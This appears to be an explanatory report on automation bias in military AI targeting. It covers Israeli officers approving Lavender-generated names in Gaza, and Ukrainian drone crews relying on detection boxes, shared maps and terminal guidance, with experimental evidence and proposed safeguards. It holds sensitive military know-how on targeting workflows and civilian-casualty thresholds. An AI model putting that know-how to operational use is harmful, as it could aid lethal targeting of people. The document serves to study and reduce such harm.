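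No lives were at stake in these studies. Shereshevsky points to research suggesting that people become more reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, which should make officers in war more careful than study participants. But war also adds pressures to rely on machines, such as anger, exhaustion and superiors who demand more targets. Participants may also have been more careful because researchers were watching. Another reader of Schneier's post wondered whether the Israeli personnel would have reacted the same way unobserved, since the paper itself mentions the reports of 20-second approvals.

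The division of labour in Gaza may have mattered more than any of this. The Israeli participants in the experiments were most wary of the AI when a strike would harm many civilians. According to B., the officer who checked a name did not deal with civilian harm, and so lacked that reason to hesitate. Civilian harm came up later in a separate examination, under limits that commanders had already set.

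### Bias or orders

All these experiments measure what people do when they are free to accept or reject advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the danger may instead come from military procedures that require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The results could be just as bad, but the cause would be a decision by senior officers rather than bias in the person using the algorithm.

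Much of the Gaza testimony fits that description. Under the male-only rule that B. described, officers would have approved the same names however much they trusted or doubted the machine's recommendations.

Organisations have built over-reliance on automation into their routines before. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which the American Patriot air-defence system contributed to three deaths. An automated aid made an identification error, and the units routinely defaulted to the automated settings. The operators may also have been biased, but different operators following the same practice would have produced the same result.

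The testimony also suggests individual bias, since B. and his colleagues relaxed their checks as they came to trust the system. The published accounts don't show whether this happened before or after the general approval. If it happened before, the officers had gradually come to rely on the system, and the order confirmed what they were already doing. Otherwise, they were using a freedom the order had given them.

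Commanders can also show automation bias. They would be over-relying on the software in the strict sense if they kept assuming 90 per cent accuracy after lowering the threshold, without checking a new sample. Accepting a 10 per cent error rate is different, because a commander can understand the software's accuracy correctly and still decide that this many wrong names is tolerable. The officers described the lower threshold, but not what their superiors believed about its effect on accuracy.

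The right remedy depends on whether the problem is individual bias or the orders officers are given. Training like West Point's might reduce individual bias, but it cannot help an officer whose orders tell him not to look at the evidence. Better orders would not help officers who approve names without checking even when they have the time and permission to check. An army could find out which problem it has by planting entries it knows to be wrong, with safeguards to remove them before any strike, and counting how many its reviewers approve under the existing rules and under stricter ones. Kahn and colleagues suggest that researchers could study the effect of orders in laboratory experiments with teams.

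*Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026, +972 Magazine) places the responsibility higher still. It argues that Israel's leaders intended the destruction, and that AI supplied targets at unprecedented speed and made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. On this account, an approval served mainly to complete the file, which would explain why B. felt he added only a stamp. The account depends on a claim about the leaders' intentions. Junior officers' testimony cannot establish that claim, although their reports of constant demands for more targets are consistent with it.

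The Israeli military rejects this description entirely. It told The Jerusalem Post in September 2026 that trained people make its targeting decisions (*IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*). B. was a trained person making such a decision, so the statement can be true without contradicting his account.

### More lawful targets, more destruction

Shereshevsky's worry that destruction could grow would remain even if every name on a list were correct and every officer examined the evidence and trusted the software exactly as much as it deserved. He and Yuval Shany, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that the law of war relies on a principle of restraint, by which armies leave some lawful targets alone. They say software erodes this restraint by bringing what an army can do closer to the limit of what the law allows.

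The rule of proportionality does little to prevent total civilian deaths from rising as software finds more targets. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and commanders apply it to one attack at a time. At the rates in Shereshevsky's example, software would find 18,250 lawful targets a year instead of 100. If every strike was proportionate, no approval was mistaken, and each strike killed one civilian, deaths would still rise from 100 to 18,250 a year.

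An army also needs aircraft and bombs, so actual attacks would rise less steeply, as they did in Gaza. Shereshevsky leaves open whether states in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without such software. The New York Times found that Israel used up much of its pre-war target database within days, which gives his argument some support. Without software to generate more targets, an army that runs out has to slow down, find more by hand or attack with less justification.

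He thinks the danger is greatest where the two sides hate each other. Moral restraint is then weak, and the inability to find more targets may be the main thing holding an army back.

One response that Shereshevsky and Shany consider is a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that rely on such software. The law could presume a strike unlawful if expected civilian deaths exceeded a fixed number, or it could allow these strikes only against high-value targets, which would have ruled out bombing junior militants at home on Lavender's recommendation. Shereshevsky concedes that states would struggle to agree on what counts as high value, and that defenders might respond by placing more fighters among civilians. A fixed number can also become an allowance. Israeli officers said that a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target made strikes easier to approve.

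## How automation bias enters through drone screens and shared maps

Ukrainian drone crews rarely approve lists of names. They encounter software as an alert beside a video feed, a coloured box around a vehicle, a symbol on the Delta map, or a lock that holds the drone on course after the pilot lets go of the controls. A crew can rely too much on any of these, and the resulting mistake is different for each.

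### The equipment Avengers misses

*Smart weapons*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, gives Avengers' detection rate as 70 per cent and its detection time as 2.2 seconds per item. The ministry had published both figures earlier in *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*. An October 2025 report by UNITED24 Media adds that the 70 per cent refers to "unique" units and that night detection was still in development.

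"Unique" presumably means that a vehicle counts once however often drones film it. If so, the software's chance of spotting it in any one video could be much lower than 70 per cent. Suppose three drones film each vehicle, the software's chance of spotting it is independent in each video, and one alert counts as finding it. The software could then find 70 per cent of the vehicles with only a 33 per cent chance of spotting one in each video.

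In about September 2024 the ministry reported, in *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, that Avengers was finding 12,000 vehicles and other pieces of equipment a week. If that was 70 per cent of what the cameras showed, they showed about 17,140 and the software missed about 5,140. Crews who kept searching and found half of the missed items would leave about 2,570 unnoticed. Crews who only responded to alerts would leave all 5,140 unnoticed, making twice as many omission errors.

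Those crews might still do better than they did without the software. If people searching alone found half of the items, they would miss about 8,570 a week. The ministry also says Avengers reduces mistakes caused by fatigue, which is plausible for people who watch video for hours.

The missed items are probably harder to see than the rest. The ministry trains its models on 5 million labelled frames, mostly from Delta, and people can label only what somebody has noticed, so guns hidden in a new way would be rare in the data. A missed gun mainly endangers Ukrainian soldiers. Civilians are at risk when an operator assumes that no alert means nobody else is there. The ministry's description of the training data mentions tanks, artillery, infantry and several kinds of drone, but no civilians.

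The 70 per cent also says nothing about false alerts, which affect how readily operators accept the correct ones.

A unit could check whether crews have stopped searching by having someone count the vehicles in random hours of recorded video, with the alerts hidden, and comparing that count with what Avengers and the crews reported at the time. It could also assign one person to search a few live feeds with the alerts switched off.

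### Boxes on the pilot's display

Some drones show the software's suggestions on the pilot's screen. OSINTukraine's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* (2025) summarises the German newspaper Bild's analysis of strike videos from the Azov corps, filmed near Pokrovsk. In the videos, green boxes surround possible targets and purple boxes surround objects the software has recognised. A box turns red when the operator approves an attack with the cursor. A Ukrainian source who works on deploying the drones told Bild that specialists prefer to call this "advanced computer vision" rather than AI.

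The colours do not mean the same thing on every screen. In the command post that Méheut and Konovalova visited, a red frame marked a running soldier before anyone had sent a drone after him. In an April 2026 video described in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a red square marks a potential target. Someone used to the first display could think a red frame on another means that a colleague has already approved the attack.

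A box draws the pilot's eye away from anyone outside it and also suggests an identity. The software is fairly good at telling a tank from a person. But Kate Bondar, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent for *AI drones in Ukraine* in 2025 that nobody had solved the problem of telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. This is partly because most of Ukraine's video comes from cheap analogue cameras. A pilot makes a commission error if he takes a box around a vehicle as proof that the vehicle is Russian and military.

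The operator may have only seconds to consider the target. The Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukrainian crews use against lorries on Russian supply roads, acquires targets from an average of 300 to 500 metres, according to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*. It can strike at 200 km/h, which leaves 5 to 9 seconds, about as long as the West Point cadets had for each aircraft and less than half of B.'s 20 seconds. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from early 2025, gives an average recognition range in combat of 1 km for Ukrainian systems in general, which would allow 18 seconds at the same speed. The operator may have been watching the road for longer, and sometimes a second drone observes the target, but the details become visible only as the attack drone gets close.

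Russian crews have painted lorries with black and white stripes, apparently to confuse the software. A Hornet operator with the call sign Malina said "we welcome their painting efforts" but would not explain why (Okunev, 2026, *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front*). The stripes help a human viewer pick out military lorries, because a plain lorry could be carrying shells or flour, but civilians have little reason to paint stripes on theirs.

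Designers could reduce both errors by labelling objects "vehicle" rather than "target", using the same colours on every screen, and letting the operator hide the boxes to look at the whole scene. Crews could also routinely check the area around a box before approving it. A Hornet's final approach leaves hardly any time for this, so someone would have to do it earlier, from another drone.

### Random advice about simulated drone targets

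In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (*Scientific Reports*, 2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested how easily a machine can change people's minds about what they have seen. They ran two experiments framed as drone missions over 12 sites. At each site, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried.

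A robot then agreed or disagreed with each participant's first answer. It had introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that its responses were random. They answered again and decided whether to fire a missile, without ever learning which answers were right. The researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike to make them take the task seriously.

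| | Laboratory: 135 students | Online: 423 US adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

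The rates of changed answers include cases where the participant was right to switch from a wrong answer. If students were as accurate in the rounds with disagreement as they were overall, the published figures imply that they gave up about 53 per cent of their correct answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. The same calculation does not work for the online group, because it would mean that people abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones, and the researchers found the opposite in their own model.

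The damage was also limited to the rounds in which the robot disagreed with the students. Over all rounds, their accuracy fell from 72 to about 63 per cent. But deferring to the robot was a very poor strategy because it disagreed at random, so it was right in only about 28 per cent of disagreements, when the student had been wrong.

A humanlike appearance made little difference in the online experiment. Participants who dealt with a humanoid robot changed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements, compared with 65.1 per cent for those who dealt with a plain machine that reported its verdict in a text box. A label on a pilot's screen could plausibly have a similar influence. Participants were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which is mildly reassuring.

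Cadets in the West Point experiment followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, much less often than Holbrook's participants. Training may explain some of the difference, but the tasks also differed. The cadets could examine the aircraft, while Holbrook's participants saw the symbol only briefly and had to identify it after it was gone. They rated their confidence at about 55 out of 100. In the laboratory, initial confidence was 49 among those who changed their answers and 66 among those who kept them.

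A pilot with a clear view of a vehicle is more like the cadets, or the Australian trainees who watched labelled video and mostly ignored the labels, while a pilot whose picture breaks up after one look is closer to Holbrook's participants. Pilots are therefore likely to defer to the software most when the video is worst, which is also when software using the same camera is more likely to be wrong.

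Holbrook and colleagues tested students and online volunteers, and they stress that their task does not resemble real military procedure. Soldiers may be more sceptical of machines in some respects. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study with military participants, one participant wrote of the robot adviser, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But that robot gave moral advice, and a soldier who thinks a computer has no morals can still believe it when it marks a blurred shape as a tank.

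Holbrook and colleagues suggest two possible remedies, which are making people think before they receive the machine's advice and showing the advice only on request. Similar measures reduced overreliance in an earlier study about planning healthy meals. In Ukraine, they would suit an operator at a Vezha dashboard better than the pilot of a diving drone.

### Symbols that the next crew inherits

When an operator accepts an alert and publishes it, the software's suggestion becomes an entry on the Delta map under a person's name. Andreasen, writing for the Modern War Institute, considers it a strength of Delta that "each user inherits the work already completed", but users also inherit mistakes. If an operator accepts the label "howitzer" after a one-second glance, the next crew sees a colleague's report of a howitzer.

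The colleague's name may make the error harder to catch. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were more willing to act on intelligence from human officers than from AI. If Ukrainian crews feel the same way, a person's approval removes the suspicion they would have had of the software. Andreasen says an entry can include a source, but he does not say whether Delta shows which entries began with Avengers.

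An entry can also look better supported than it is. If a second reconnaissance crew goes looking for the reported howitzer and adds its own sighting, the entry will show two observations, but they are no more independent than the repeated reviews of the Minab file.

A map of moving vehicles can also become unreliable quickly, even when almost every entry was right at the start. As an invented example, suppose 95 per cent of new entries are correct and one in five of the vehicles still in position leaves every ten minutes. Ten minutes after the last sighting, 76 per cent of the symbols would still show the right object in the right place. After half an hour, only 49 per cent would.

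A strike crew can check the record behind a symbol, but a tidy symbol gives it little reason to suspect a problem. Delta's designers could fade symbols as the last sighting ages and mark those that began as software alerts. A commander who wants an independent second opinion could send the next crew to the coordinates without telling them what the first crew saw.

An FPV pilot whose drone reaches an empty field will notice that the map symbol is out of date. He is less likely to notice a wrong label if the object looks roughly like what he expected. Artillery crews won't notice either error unless an observer is watching the target.

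### After the pilot lets go

Before terminal guidance can take over, the pilot has to select an object on the screen while he still has video. The simplest version follows a patch of pixels, which it can lose when a vehicle drives into shadow or behind trees. Newer versions recognise the object itself. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law sells guidance modules for about $70, told the Kyiv Independent that this helps a drone keep tracking a target through such changes.

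Recognition brings a different risk. In Hunder's *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex says that his system has a memory of motorcycles, cars and other objects, and that if he aims near a car, the software adjusts to the car. This helps if he meant the car, but if he meant a gun beside it, the drone may attack the car instead. Simpler systems also go wrong. In footage from January 2024, described in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

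Published hit rates vary a good deal:

- Azhnyuk said that one brigade's preliminary results with his products rose from 20 to 80 per cent.
- CSIS reports an increase from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent for drones with autonomous navigation, but adds that Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point.
- RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that the first ten test launches with The Fourth Law's module all hit their targets.
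- The commander of the Typhoon drone unit called his own tests "quite inconclusive", because the target had to stand out clearly from the background (Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate*).

Ten hits in a row is a good result, but the test is small. A drone with a true hit rate of 75 per cent would manage it about one time in eighteen. The percentages also do not show whether the other drones crashed in a field or locked on to the wrong car, a difference that matters greatly to a civilian near the target.

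Andreasen's experienced pilots often fly the last part by hand because it gives them a higher hit rate and a chance to notice a wrong lock. A skilled pilot can also choose the exact aim point, follow a moving target and cope with one that is partly hidden. Pilots turn to the software mainly when the link starts to fail.

This and reports that AI guidance is now everywhere can both be true, because a drone may carry guidance that its pilot uses only when he has to. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for FPV drones and to 2026 for the fixed-wing drones that strike supply roads. The type of aircraft also matters. A Ukrainian manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances but only "mediocrely" on the small drones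 used near the front.

Pilots will have less reason to watch the software as it improves. An Azov officer told The War Zone that automation lets his unit launch several drones at once (*Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*). An operator flying three drones cannot watch three final approaches closely, and may not notice a lock drifting off its target even when the video is clear.

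The remedy is for the pilot to keep watching and be ready to take over, but once the link breaks, nobody can correct the drone. The Fourth Law's module guides an FPV drone for the last 400 to 500 metres, which takes 14 to 18 seconds at an assumed 100 km/h, long enough for someone to walk out of a house. Locking on later would shorten this time but leave more of the flight exposed to jamming. Engineers could also program the drone to abandon the attack if the object it is following stops resembling the one the pilot chose.

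### What drones could do alone by late 2026

Ukrainian units were using more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems to strike targets in 2026, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, which wants such technology on every front-line drone. The ministry says a human operator makes the final decision on which target to attack. But in June it said that when the target is an air-defence position, the AI identifies the launcher or radar, "automatically designates the target" and steers the drone into its dive (Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026)). Both statements can be true if a person has already chosen the position and the software only picks which part of it to hit, though the software would still be making a choice that a pilot used to make.

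The Azov officer told The War Zone that the AI on his unit's drones can recognise a type of target and attack it without the operator. The unit's policy is that only the operator decides, because "we do not want to over rely on the artificial intelligence". He also said that a person "usually" takes the final decision, which is slightly weaker than the policy.

These drones are no longer experimental. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to September 2026, or about 110 a day, and most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting, according to a defence source cited in Rozouvan's *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (2026). That is still few compared with the 8,300 drone hits a day that Ukraine recorded in October. Defences against drones are already about as automated as they can be with a person still involved. Euromaidan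 Press' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered turret that can shoot down FPVs* (2026) describes a turret that Ukraine began using in combat in May. It detects drones and calculates their paths, and the operator only presses a button to confirm. A mistake with the turret would usually destroy a friendly drone rather than kill someone.

The best-known claim that Ukrainian drones killed people without a human decision concerns a test around mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes ten drones that cut their communications near Chasiv Yar, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked. A second article, *Line Crossed?* (2026), citing New Scientist, says two Russian soldiers died and calls the test a one-off. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. With their communications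 cut, the drones would have sent back no video that could confirm the claim. According to Tom's Hardware, Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, but officials were discussing with companies whether to relax the rule.

The evidence is stronger for Russia. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian analysts found that the drones they recovered had computers able to run recognition software but none of the parts an operator would need to control them. CSIS says Russia has kept deploying the V2U despite civilian casualties. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and attack targets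 without an operator.

By early December 2026, Ukraine had fielded both displays that mark targets for approval and terminal guidance that finishes an attack, but there was no officially confirmed case of its drones choosing people to kill.

### Confirming a box and approving a name

The Hornet crews come closest to working through a list. Intelligence officers tell the Azov corps which types of vehicle and cargo matter most, each unit takes a section of road, and its drones fly there in "hunting mode". The software identifies and ranks vehicles, according to Bild. The operator places a cursor on one and gives a "confirm" command.

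The pace of strikes has also increased. Okunev writes that launching a single scarcer Ukrainian drone of similar range takes days of planning and target verification, whereas Hornet crews run a "carousel", with the next drone ready as soon as one hits. He estimates that one crew made as many successful strikes in a day as a well-known brigade had made in a month the previous winter. Some of that verification was probably meant to avoid wasting an expensive drone, but it would also have protected civilians. A cheap drone removes the financial reason for it.

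One important difference is that the Hornet operator sees the vehicle he is about to hit. How much this helps depends on the target. If the software draws a box around a rocket launcher, he can confirm at a glance that it is military. If it boxes an ordinary lorry on a road near Donetsk, he can confirm only that it is a lorry. Whether it belongs to the army depends on the cargo, the driver or the convoy, and 5 to 9 seconds of video may show none of these. If he then approves the lorry because the software boxed it, his check resembles B.'s check that a name belonged to a man, because what he has confirmed is true but does not settle whether he may attack.

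Whether the pilot or the software searches first also matters. A pilot who waits for the software to mark a possible target has no earlier judgement of his own to compare with the software's, and neither did the officers in Gaza. Crews who stop searching because Avengers or the onboard software does it for them become less likely to form their own judgement first, even if nobody orders them to rely on the software.

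Hornet operators get more feedback than the officers in Gaza had, because they watch the drone fly in and can see if it swerves towards the wrong vehicle. But they are much less likely to learn who was driving the vehicle they meant to hit.

The Azov corps could test how much its operators contribute by showing them recorded flights with and without the software's boxes and comparing which vehicles they choose to attack. It could include recordings in which the software has boxed a civilian lorry or a Ukrainian vehicle. If operators confirm nearly all of those too, they contribute little more than the person who presses the button at the turret, even though their decisions can kill people.
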